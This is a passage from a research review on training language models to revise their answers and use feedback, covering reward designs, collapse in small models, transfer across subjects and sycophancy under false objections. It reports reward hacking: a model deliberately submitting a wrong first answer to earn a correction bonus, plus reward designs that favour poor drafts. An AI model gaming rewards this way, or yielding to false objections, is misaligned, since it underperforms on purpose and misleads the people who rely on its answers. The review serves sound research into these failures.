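This rule also changes what the bonus does. The second attempt's reward is *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁), which equals (1 + *α*)*r*₂ − *αr*₁. The first answer is already fixed when the model writes the second, so the last term is the same for every possible second answer. In this kind of reinforcement learning, such a constant has no effect on average. With *α* = 10, the bonus therefore in effect multiplies the second attempt's usual reward by eleven. It rewards correct second answers more strongly but doesn't separately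 reward improvement, which may be why removing it lowered the score by only 1.8 points.

The incentive to get the first attempt wrong can return if that attempt also receives credit for the second. Suppose the first attempt receives its own reward, *r*₁, plus a fraction *γ* of the second attempt's reward, which includes a bonus for improvement. Its total is then *r*₁ + *γ*(*r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). For a given second answer, a correct first attempt lowers this total whenever *γα* is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues tried *γ* = 0.8 with *α* = 1, which is below that threshold, and the model stopped revising its answers.

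Later researchers, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), did observe deliberate mistakes. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, to write a first answer, a marker and a second answer in one response. They used a reward from an earlier method, which gave 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers and −0.25 for a right answer followed by a wrong one. This single reward applied to the whole response, so a wrong first answer was rewarded along with its correction.

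After about 200 training steps, the model began to exploit this. One problem gave the ratio of two lengths as 2:5 and the longer length as 25. The model calculated the shorter length as 10, checked it and identified option B as correct, but submitted D as its first answer. After the marker, it worked through the problem again and submitted B, which earned the full reward. This behaviour made training unstable and eventually reduced the model's overall accuracy.

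Tang and colleagues found the same with charts. Their model wrote a program, received either the resulting chart or an error message, and wrote a second program. The chart received a score out of 100 for how closely its text, colours, layout and type matched the original. The table compares several ways of training the model, all using this score and a small reward for correct formatting.

| What the training rewarded | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Program repeated |
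|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Second attempt, plus a bonus for improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus half the first attempt's reward | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Second attempts that share a first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempts, then the whole exchange | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

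The model in the second row has by far the largest net gain, 17.6 points, mostly because its first drafts are very poor. Its final charts are hardly better than those in the first row. Rewarding the first attempt as well fixed the drafts, but the model went back to repeating itself.

The approach in the fourth row works better because it compares revisions of the same draft. For each chart, the model writes one first program and eight possible revisions of it, and training adjusts only the second attempt, based on how the eight compare. A poor draft lowers the starting point for all eight equally, so the model gains nothing by writing one. Tang and colleagues then trained both attempts together, which improved the final charts and kept most of the revising.

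The practical benefit was modest. The model trained with the full reward, which also included another model's judgement of the charts, scored 84.8 after two attempts. A version trained on single attempts scored 84.3 after one attempt. Among charts that rendered both times, the two-attempt model improved 7.3% and made 4.5% worse. Much of the remaining gain came from repairing programs that had crashed, where the error message had already revealed the problem.

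### Collapse in small models

SCoRe's first stage assumes that a model can change its second answer without changing its first. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that this assumption fails for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. During stage one, the penalty on first attempts grew out of control and the reward fell to zero.

The researchers attribute Qwen's collapse to its two attempts being nearly identical. When its second answer was wrong, Qwen had changed almost nothing 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Any training that altered Qwen's second answer therefore also altered its first and triggered the penalty. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to write second answers that differed from its first ones, and that copy did not collapse under the same penalty. Llama collapsed even without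 the penalty, and the researchers suspect that an all-or-nothing reward gave it too few successes to learn from.

Their own method, CoCoS, drops the strong penalty and gives partial credit, rewarding a program for the share of its tests that it passes. The reward for a pair of attempts is (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + 0.5*r*₁, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the first and second attempts. When the researchers removed the 0.5*r*₁ term, the model often learned to score lower on its first attempt, which left more room for improvement. When they raised the term's weight to 1, *r*₁ cancelled out and the model failed to learn to correct itself.

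On MBPP, Qwen trained with CoCoS scored 45.0% on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. It corrected 20.0% of its wrong answers and made 4.0% of its right answers wrong. A separately trained corrector fixed 19.9% of wrong answers but made 14.2% of right ones wrong. With an all-or-nothing reward, CoCoS reached only 51.2% on the second attempt, so partial credit accounts for some of the benefit. On HumanEval, which was not in the training data, Qwen corrected only about 4% of its wrong answers, though it made no right answers wrong.

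The CoCoS reward should still encourage bad drafts. It simplifies to *r*₂ − 0.5*r*₁, which gives 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and only 0.5 for two right answers. This favors a wrong first attempt more than the reward in Ding and colleagues' experiment did, and it again applies to both attempts. Yet Qwen's first answers were about as accurate as those of models trained in other ways. The reason is unclear, but small models may write such similar attempts that they struggle to make the first worse without also harming the second, although they did so when the researchers removed the 0.5*r*₁ term.

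### Training on constructed corrections

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes occurs, and successful corrections can be very rare. When Ding and colleagues added "Wait" after the answers of a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, only 0.3% of responses went from wrong to right. The share stayed below 1% even with a prompt that encouraged reflection during training. When only the final answer was rewarded, accuracy before and after the attempted correction stayed almost identical throughout training.

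The Octopus method builds the missing examples from the model's own attempts. For each problem, the model writes eight responses, each containing a complete first and second solution. Combining every first solution with every second one gives 64 pairs. Octopus keeps the eight original responses and adds eight recombined ones, chosen to balance right and wrong final answers. Among pairs that end correctly, it gives priority to those that begin with a wrong answer.

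Stage one trains only the second solution and keeps the first close to what the original model would write. Stage two also trains the first solution, but only in pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. This removes the incentive for deliberate mistakes, because a successful correction never reinforces the wrong answer before it.

Octopus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.2% to 71.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 responses per problem reached 70.7%, but each training step took about 38% longer. Octopus reached 67.4% without the recombined pairs and 68.6% with randomly chosen pairs, so the choice of pairs contributed more than their number.

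These scores are for final answers, so they don't measure how much the model learned about revising. On one benchmark, MMStar, answers after the marker were more accurate than those before it, but the researchers did not publish correction and abandonment rates. The construction is also limited because a recombined second solution originally followed a different first answer, so it can't respond to the specific error it now follows. It teaches the model to solve the problem again after a wrong answer, which is useful but doesn't require finding the mistake.

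In one published example, the model found its mistake on its second attempt. It had to count the years in which a line on a chart was above 4%, and it left out 2010, when the value was 4.1%. It recounted within its first solution but still missed 2010. In its second solution, it included 2010 and noted that it had missed that year earlier. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the model's ordinary checking and its trained second attempt could give different results.

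### Rewarding corrections to single steps

A model can also learn to correct itself partway through a solution, without being asked. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that trains on fixed preference pairs instead of fresh attempts. The first stage teaches the model to prefer a right step to a wrong one. The second leaves the wrong step in the text and teaches the model to prefer flagging the error and then giving the right step over continuing with the next wrong step. A variant adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error.

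The researchers tested seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The average gains below, in points, come from the published results. The training problems came from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school problems. GaoKao 2023 (Chinese university entrance questions) and OCW (undergraduate science questions) were not used in training.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | GaoKao 2023 | OCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
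| First stage only | +0.9 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Both stages | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.8 | +3.8 |

Learning to correct steps added only 0.2 points on MATH beyond learning to choose good ones. It added 2.5 points on OCW, but that test has only 272 questions. The second stage also involved more training, and the researchers did not compare it with extending the first stage by the same amount.

A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that catching more errors does not guarantee better answers. Two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, flagged 49.9% and 54.6% of wrong steps but scored 48.5% and 48.7% on MATH, below the untrained model's 50.4%. The two-stage method flagged only 33.2% of wrong steps but scored 51.0%. With explanations, these figures rose to 35.9% and 51.7%.

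The researchers conclude that their models correct themselves more selectively. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include how often each model wrongly flagged correct steps, which would show it directly. Their other measure, the "self-correction rate", is hard to interpret because they define it as the share of solutions with a self-correction that end correctly, then discuss it as though it measured how often models correct themselves. By the stated definition, LEMMA's corrections led to right answers more often than the two-stage method's (45.3% against 28.8%).

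### Revision without an answer key

All of these methods use known answers, tests or a teacher to decide which attempt is better. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model could gain by deciding this for itself. In the paper's method, RevisionSE, one model writes a solution, judges it, gives feedback and revises. When the model judges the draft wrong and the revision right, preference training teaches it to favour the revision.

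They trained Gemma 3 models on Knights and Knaves puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For comparison, they trained other copies on pairs of right and wrong solutions chosen with the answer key. Every model answered each test puzzle once, without revising, so the results measure first answers.

| Model | Before training | RevisionSE | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
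| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained nothing from RevisionSE. It often judged solutions badly, and its feedback could turn a right solution into a wrong one. The largest model, at 12B parameters, gained almost as much as it did from the answer key. The middle model still fell short on harder puzzles. On those with six to eight people, RevisionSE raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 17.1%, compared with 21.4% for the answer key. The 12B model reached 27.5% on the same puzzles, about the same as with the answer key.

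Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model on 20,000 more varied problems, including proofs and science questions whose answers a program can't easily check. They used a simpler version in which the model judged its solutions but did not revise them. Accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 89%. They suspect the gains were small because the model could not reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one. But the training problems also differed from the test problems, and without an answer key they could not separate the two explanations.

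## Whether the skill carries over to new subjects and new kinds of feedback

A model that revises well only on problems like those it was trained on may have learned little more than what a correction in that subject looks like. SCoRe's gains carried over from one set of short Python tasks to another, but the two sets are very similar. If a model trained on mathematics then made better use of a failed software test, that would be stronger evidence that the skill carries over, because the wording of a mathematical correction would not help it there.

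*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues) and *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues), both from Google DeepMind in February 2026, report this kind of transfer. The first paper's five authors all worked on the second, so the two are not independent.

### A teacher that has the answer

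Both methods turn a problem with a checkable answer into a conversation. The model being trained, called the student, attempts the problem. If a program finds the answer correct, the conversation ends and the student receives a reward. If not, a teacher model reads the attempt alongside information the student can't see, such as the solution or the results of software tests. The teacher, which is instructed not to reveal the answer, comments on the mistake, and the student tries again. If the student reaches the turn limit without a correct answer, it receives no reward.

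The teacher can be a frozen copy of the student, since its comments are useful because of the extra information it has. During a conversation, the student can improve only by using the text in its context. Training then makes successful conversations more likely, which can reinforce ways of using comments as well as solutions to particular problems.

This reward is less prone to behaviour collapse than the two-attempt rewards were. If the student can't solve a problem at first, it gets no reward for repeating its best answer. But as with those rewards, the student can succeed without using the comments, and it never has to defend a right answer.

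Cook and colleagues call their version social meta-learning, after a term for how children learn to learn from other people. Klissarov and colleagues call theirs RL2F, short for reinforcement learning with language feedback.

### From mathematics to code and back

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. Conversations had at most four turns, and the reward was multiplied by 0.7 with each turn, which favoured early success. They tested the model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where the teacher saw test results instead of a solution. The model did about as well on the first turn as the original model and a version trained on single answers, then increasingly outperformed both on later turns. Training on programming problems also improved the use of feedback in mathematics.

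The model had practised with four turns, and it kept improving beyond them in tests of up to ten. SCoRe's gains levelled off after the second attempt, but its model received no new information on later attempts, whereas a teacher writes a new comment each time.

Stronger teachers gave more useful comments during a test, but students that had trained with them did about as well as the others when all of them were tested with the same teacher. Apparently the students learned a way of responding to comments more than the knowledge the comments contained.

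Another benchmark, Lost in Conversation, gives a different kind of feedback. It splits a problem into pieces, and a simulated user reveals one piece per turn without commenting on the model's attempts. The exchange ends when the model gives the right answer or the pieces run out. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's mathematics problems after different kinds of training on Omni-MATH.

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
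|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Imitation of solutions | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in conversation | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Reinforcement learning on single answers gave the best results on whole problems but hardly helped when the problem arrived in pieces. Training in conversation raised scores on problems given in pieces by 7.2 points, although the model still scored 24 points lower on them than on whole problems. Imitating successful conversations produced 4.4 of those 7.2 points, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on reinforcement learning. On new Omni-MATH problems, however, reinforcement learning was clearly better than imitation.

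When a problem is incomplete, a model can also ask for what is missing. Training in conversation made this only slightly more common, so the researchers added an earlier imitation stage. For this stage, they replaced some of the student's wrong replies with questions, less often as the conversation went on. The model wrote these questions with the solution in view so that they would be useful. After both stages, it was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question on Lost in Conversation as before training, mostly because of the imitation examples rather than the reward. It also made far fewer premature attempts.

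### Three new subjects and ten new tasks

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, on a private set of hard mathematics problems. They then tested it in conversation with a teacher on three other subjects: puzzles about finding the rule that transforms a coloured grid (ARC-AGI), competitive programming (Codeforces) and linguistic puzzles (Linguini).

| Subject | Untrained | Trained on single answers | RL2F |
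|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Average | 31.9% | 31.9% | 38.9% |

Across the three subjects, training on single answers added nothing on average, while RL2F added seven points. Two thirds of that gain came from Linguini, and the other two subjects improved by an average of 3.4 points.

In a second set of ten tasks, the model had no teacher and got feedback only from the task itself. It played games such as poker and Wordle, navigated mazes, edited code and recommended films. Klissarov and colleagues report an average score of 46.9 before training, 51.7 after RL2F and 46.5 after training on single answers. The ten scores they list instead average 48.8 before RL2F and 53.5 after, but the gain is almost the same.

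Three tasks account for most of the gain. The model gained 19 points on the Only Connect wall, a puzzle about sorting words into groups, 12.5 on mazes and 8.5 on decoding circuits. On circuits, training on single answers helped even more. The other seven tasks improved by an average of 1.1 points, though two got worse, with code editing falling from 21.3 to 18.7 and word chaining from 36.5 to 35.5. Training on single answers lowered code editing much more, to 12.2, so the loss may come from training on mathematics rather than from the conversations.

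### Fewer turns than in training

Cook and colleagues' model could handle longer conversations than those it was trained on, but other agents have done badly in shorter ones. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four interactive tasks. On a programming task with a limit of ten turns, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight runs from 48.3% to 59.0%. With a quarter of the usual turns, the trained agent solved 29.2% and the untrained one 34.0%. The gain from training also disappeared or reversed on the other three tasks when the turn limit was cut this much.

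To find out why, Zhu and colleagues gave the trained and untrained agents identical histories and compared their next steps. The trained agent's step was better in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling in. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained agent finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained agent.

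Reinforcement learning therefore made the agents better at recovering from errors but not at taking ordinary steps. Because the histories were identical, the advantage can't come from having reached an easier position. This is good evidence of a skill specific to recovering from mistakes, although the agents were tested on the same kinds of task they had trained on.

The researchers largely removed the weakness by varying the turn limit during training. The programming agent then solved 38.1% of the problems with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with the full number. A tight limit makes the early steps matter more because the agent may not have enough turns to repair them later.

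### Learning to predict the teacher's critique

In the experiments with a teacher, the model still relied on the teacher to find its mistakes, so Klissarov and colleagues also trained it to predict the teacher's comments. The teacher could see the solution when writing them, but the model had to predict them from the conversation alone. To do this well, it had to learn what tends to be wrong with similar attempts.

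In the test, the model criticised its own attempts without access to the solution and then revised them. It improved much more over successive rounds than models without this training. It even did better than a model receiving comments from a teacher that had the solution, which is surprising if the comments are valuable because the teacher has the solution.

A partial explanation may be that learning to predict critiques also improves a model's answers. Song and colleagues tested a similar method separately. They added a second goal to the reward for two attempts, so that training maximised

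(expected reward over both attempts) − *λ* × (average of −log p(*f* | *x*, *y*))

Here *y* is an attempt, *f* is the critique of it, and *λ* is the weight on predicting critiques. On Knights and Knaves, first-try accuracy reached 88.0%, versus 35.2% for the two-attempt reward alone. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the gain was smaller, from 52.3% to 56.7%. Song and colleagues argue that successes are rare early in training, so the reward carries little information, whereas every failed attempt comes with a detailed critique.

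They also let the model criticise and revise its own answers for up to five rounds. In mathematics, rewarding it for critiques that led to better second answers helped no more than ordinary two-attempt training. When training also included predicting outside critiques, the model improved clearly more between rounds, though the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on critiques of web answers but not on revising, and it gained nothing from criticising itself. The models in the newer experiments were trained on critiques of their own latest attempts and rewarded for the revisions that followed, which probably explains much of the difference.

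These results show that a model can do without a teacher's comments, but it still gets some help if a checker stops it at the first right answer.

### Other explanations for the gains

Transfer shows that something general has changed in the model, but not necessarily its ability to use feedback. The table lists the main alternative explanations and the relevant controls in the two Google DeepMind papers.

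| Possible explanation | Control | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model got better at the training subject | Training on single answers | Similar first answers, but much less gain from conversation |
| The model produced more text during training | Single-answer training with four times as many answers per problem | Similar first answers, but a widening gap in later turns |
| The model got used to long conversations | Training with replies that contain no information | Neither paper has this control |
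| The model became readier to change any answer | Objections to right answers | Neither paper has this control |
| The teacher's hints gave the answer away | A search for leaks, and tasks without a teacher | Leaks can't explain all of the gains |

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, had already run something close to the missing control for long conversations. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems and replied to every wrong answer only with a request to try again. This raised success over several turns by up to 14% compared with training on single answers, and the benefit carried over to other subjects. The request doesn't describe the error, so the model can't have learned to interpret critiques from it. Some of the transfer in the Google DeepMind papers could also come from practice at retrying.

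What it may have learned is to stop repeating itself. After training on single answers, Liu and colleagues' model gave the same wrong answer five times running in 70% of its failures. They explain this with the chance that two independent answers to a question *x* are identical:

Σ p(*y* | *x*)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*. Reinforcement learning on single answers concentrates probability on a few answers, which raises this chance. A model that gives its favourite answer 93% of the time will give it five times running on about 70% of questions, even if it takes no notice of the conversation.

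A model can appear to transfer the skill to new subjects just by not repeating its wrong answers. Liu and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was right, and their test sets included MMLU, whose questions have four options. A model that never repeats an option will find the right one within four attempts, whether or not it understands the subject. Ruling out an answer after being told it is wrong is a sensible use of feedback, but a model can do it without re-examining the question.

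Cook, Klissarov and their colleagues also count a problem as solved once any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it starts afresh. Its chance of solving it within ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the chance stays at 10% if it keeps repeating its first answer. Greater variety in the answers could therefore be enough on its own to make the measured success rate rise with every turn. Klissarov and colleagues attribute their gains to greater "plasticity", and in their examples the untrained model often repeats a wrong answer word for word.

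Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, provide independent evidence that making a model rely less on its earlier answers can transfer. They studied conversations in which a user adds information or corrects a mistaken condition, using problems that the models could usually solve when stated in full. GPT-4o classified 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers as stemming from the models' own earlier replies. Final answers resembled the previous reply just as closely when that reply had misled the model as when it had not.

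Chen and colleagues then trained models on conversations in which the models did worse than when given the full problem at once. They rewarded correct answers, and also final replies to which the original model would have assigned a high probability given the full problem. This training on mathematics conversations also improved results in code. The second reward depends on the content of the problem, so it teaches more than changing an answer for its own sake. However, in every training conversation, the model's earlier replies had worsened its performance.

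Training can also create a general readiness to give up answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of development. The tendency to drop an answer when a user objects was largely absent before fine-tuning and present in every version after it.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a chemistry model, when told its answer was wrong, abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the objections would leave accuracy unchanged if 16% to 21% of the model's first answers were right. Its first answers were right 29% to 42% of the time, so the objections made it less accurate. Tests that stop at the first right answer can't detect such losses. Klissarov and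 colleagues acknowledge that their training might encourage sycophancy and leave the question open.

One measurement by Cook and colleagues suggests that training does more than make a model readier to change its answers. After each of the teacher's comments, they calculated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose over the conversation in a model trained on successful ten-turn conversations, but showed no clear trend in the untrained model. Readiness to change wouldn't by itself explain a steady move towards the right answer. However, the teacher had the solution, so the measurement can't show whether the model understood the comments or picked up clues in them.

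### Help hidden in the hints

Klissarov and colleagues searched the teacher's comments for leaked solutions, using a program that matched text and a model that judged whether a comment revealed the answer. They found leaks in 0.3% of cases. The conversations they checked were with untrained models, including GPT-5. A trained student might draw out different comments, for instance by asking more questions.

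In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of conversation with 13 open models and no extra training. At most 5% of comments leaked the answer, and leaks were more common when the teacher had it. If leaks were independent, a 5% rate would expose the answer at least once in 37% of conversations with nine comments, and a 0.3% rate would do so in under 3%.

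A comment can also give away most of a solution without stating it. In an example from Cupiał and colleagues, a student had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross. The teacher didn't have the answer, but it worked out how each copy should be turned and told the student, who only had to draw the grid. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, the student had to describe how the solution of an equation behaves at large distances. The student's working mentions a hint to reconsider whether the solution tends to 1, and the correct answer was 1 plus a term that shrinks to zero. The hint seems to have supplied the first term.

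Hints alone can't explain the trained model's larger gain, because the untrained model also had a teacher with the answer. But training may only have made the model better at extracting answers from hints. That would explain the Linguini results particularly well. RL2F gained most on these puzzles, and when Cupiał and colleagues gave the teacher the answers to them, accuracy after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, a much larger effect than on their other tasks.

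The tasks without a teacher are stronger evidence on this point. Nobody could give the model a solution in the maze or the word puzzle, and the simulated user in Lost in Conversation supplied only parts of the problem. The gains on these tasks must therefore come from something other than supplied solutions, but they could still come from a readiness to change course. A player stuck in a maze benefits from trying another path, and a model that receives a new fact should usually revise its answer.

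Comparing comments with bare retries would help separate the two. Cupiał and colleagues made this comparison with their untrained models, which had up to ten attempts at each problem. The table shows the average gain over the first attempt, in percentage points. In the first column, the model was only asked to revise its wrong answer. In the last, it had whichever teacher worked best for it, which somewhat inflates the gain.

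| Task | Request to revise | Its own critique | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Codeforces | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Linguini | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

Retrying alone produced roughly half the gain that feedback from the best teachers did, so the content of a good comment also matters. The choice of student model explained far more of the variation in gains than the choice of teacher. Models that gave better first answers did not always make better use of comments. For example, GPT-OSS 120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on Codeforces but finished behind it.

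Nobody has published the same comparison for a model trained by social meta-learning or RL2F. If such a model kept its whole advantage when the teacher's comments were replaced with bare requests to revise, it would have learned mainly to try something different. If the advantage appeared only with informative comments, it would have learned to use their content.

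## Feedback that is wrong

In RL2F's training conversations, every comment follows a wrong answer, so a student that examines each comment and a student that always changes its answer can both do well. Telling the two students apart would require a mistaken comment.

### How much an objection should count

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability 0.7, and a critic objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, 70 are right and 30 wrong, so the critic objects to 14 right answers and 27 wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is right after an objection is

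P(right | objection) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 0.34

The critic's silence is informative too. Of the 59 answers that draw no objection, 56 are right, so the probability rises to 0.95.

If the critic objects to right and wrong answers equally often, the two rates cancel and the probability stays at 0.7. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer gives the model no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The model may still find a mistake if it checks its answer in response, but the evidence then comes from the checking.

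How sure the model was beforehand matters as much as the critic's reliability. With the first critic, an answer that was 95% likely to be right is still 81% likely to be right after an objection. On a yes-or-no question, the model should switch only if it was less than about 82% sure. On a question with four options, an objection that lowers the answer's probability from 70% to 34% may not justify a switch. If the other three options are equally likely, each has a probability of 22%, so the model should recheck its original answer but keep it as the best guess unless it finds an error.

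*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this ideal. The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it what a second model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. They made up the second model, so they could set its answer and accuracy. If a model is 80% sure and a second model with 70% accuracy disagrees, the first model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer.

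The models, which included Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, gave opposing advice far more weight relative to supporting advice than Bayes' rule justifies. They also tended to keep answers they could see. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1% when they showed it. The first bias makes a model change its answers more often and the second less often, so its overall rate of change can be reasonable even if it weighs advice badly.

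### When objections follow only errors

If the critic never objects to a right answer, the 0.2 in the calculation becomes 0, and so does the probability that an answer is right after an objection. The best policy is then always to yield, however sure the model was of its answer.

RL2F's training conversations create this situation. Klissarov and colleagues themselves point out that the presence of a comment amounts to an extra observation of the reward. The usual set-up of Song and colleagues has the same property, since it also stopped once an answer was good enough. Tayal and colleagues warn of a similar gap in revision records that contain only sound critiques.

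None of this shows that a model trained with RL2F gives in to false objections. The reward is for solving the problem, and a model that understands the comment is more likely to solve it than one that only abandons its answer. But the training does nothing to discourage automatic yielding, and some models start out too reluctant to change their answers. In one published exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash without RL2F training responded to a valid criticism of a wrong formula by concluding that it "should stick with my answer". Yielding more readily would have helped it there. Klissarov and colleagues raised the question of whether the training encourages sycophancy, and it remains open.

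To answer this question, researchers would need to compare the trained model with more than its untrained version, because models can become easier to sway without any training on feedback. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* trained models in three stages to predict the products of chemical reactions. The models imitated a teacher's reasoning, then their own successful reasoning, and finally learned from preferences between their own right and wrong attempts. After each stage, the researchers told the 8-billion-parameter model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third.

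The model had more right answers to lose by the third stage, but that explains only part of the increase. As a share of accuracy after a neutral review, the loss was 13%, 11% and 22% at the three stages. A fair test of RL2F would therefore include a copy of the model given the same amount of training on single answers.

### Training on true and false persuasion

The obvious remedy is to include false objections in training. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, using two small models that are now old, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models discussed trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, so each discussion branched into a tree. The persuader was instructed to argue from logic, emotion or credibility in different replies, and the listener to be either receptive or resistant.

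A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it:

*s*(reply) = correct(reply) + Σ *s*(replies to it)

When two replies to the same message gave different answers, the higher-scoring one became the preferred example. The preferred reply could therefore reject a false claim in one discussion and concede a mistake in another. The researchers trained one version of each model only on examples of accepting persuasion, another only on examples of resisting it, and a third on equal numbers of both.

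The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. In the misinformation test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the mixed test, half the discussions challenged a right answer with a wrong one, and the other half did the reverse.

| Training | Misinformation adopted | Mixed test: right answers kept | Mixed test: wrong answers corrected | Mixed test: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
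| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist gave the best results on the misinformation test but the worst on the mixed test, because the model rejected most valid corrections. It also kept no more right answers than the untrained model on the mixed test, probably because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer questions at all. The trade-off is clearer in the smaller models. Training only to resist raised the share of right answers that Mistral 7B kept from 25.3% to 64.7%, but lowered the share of wrong answers it corrected from 65.6% to 22.4%.

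Balanced training improved both results for Llama 3.1 70B, and it also helped when users challenged answers without giving an argument. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to every answer, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%. Balanced training also reduced the accuracy lost in debates with the weaker 8B model. When the untrained 70B model answered first, the pair lost 82% of the 70B model's accuracy advantage over the 8B model, compared with 18% for the balanced version.

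To find out what made the balanced model change its answer, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the 8B version would do so. They used the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one, how variable its answers were, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the proposed answer was right. Their predictions were correct in 96.4% of cases. Only the two probabilities were significant predictors, and using them alone gave 95.9% accuracy. The model switched when it gave the proposed answer a higher probability than its own.

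This is much closer to reconsidering than to compliance, since the outcome depended on the model's own assessment and not on how forcefully the other speaker argued. But when that assessment is mistaken, such a model will give up a right answer for a wrong one it rates as more plausible, and it may reject a sound correction it rates as unlikely.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) found this limit when they applied balanced training to two kinds of question. Their test, DuET-PD, has 2,246 multiple-choice questions, some on academic and professional knowledge and some on recognising the safe answer in a sensitive situation. After the model answers, the user spends three turns arguing for a plausible wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after the third turn.

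| Questions | Training | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 98.7% | 96.7% | +2 points |
| Knowledge | Resisting only | 14.4% | 6.6% | +8 points |
| Knowledge | Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | +16 points |
| Safety | None | 71.7% | 94.2% | −23 points |
| Safety | Resisting only | 1.2% | 0.7% | +1 point |
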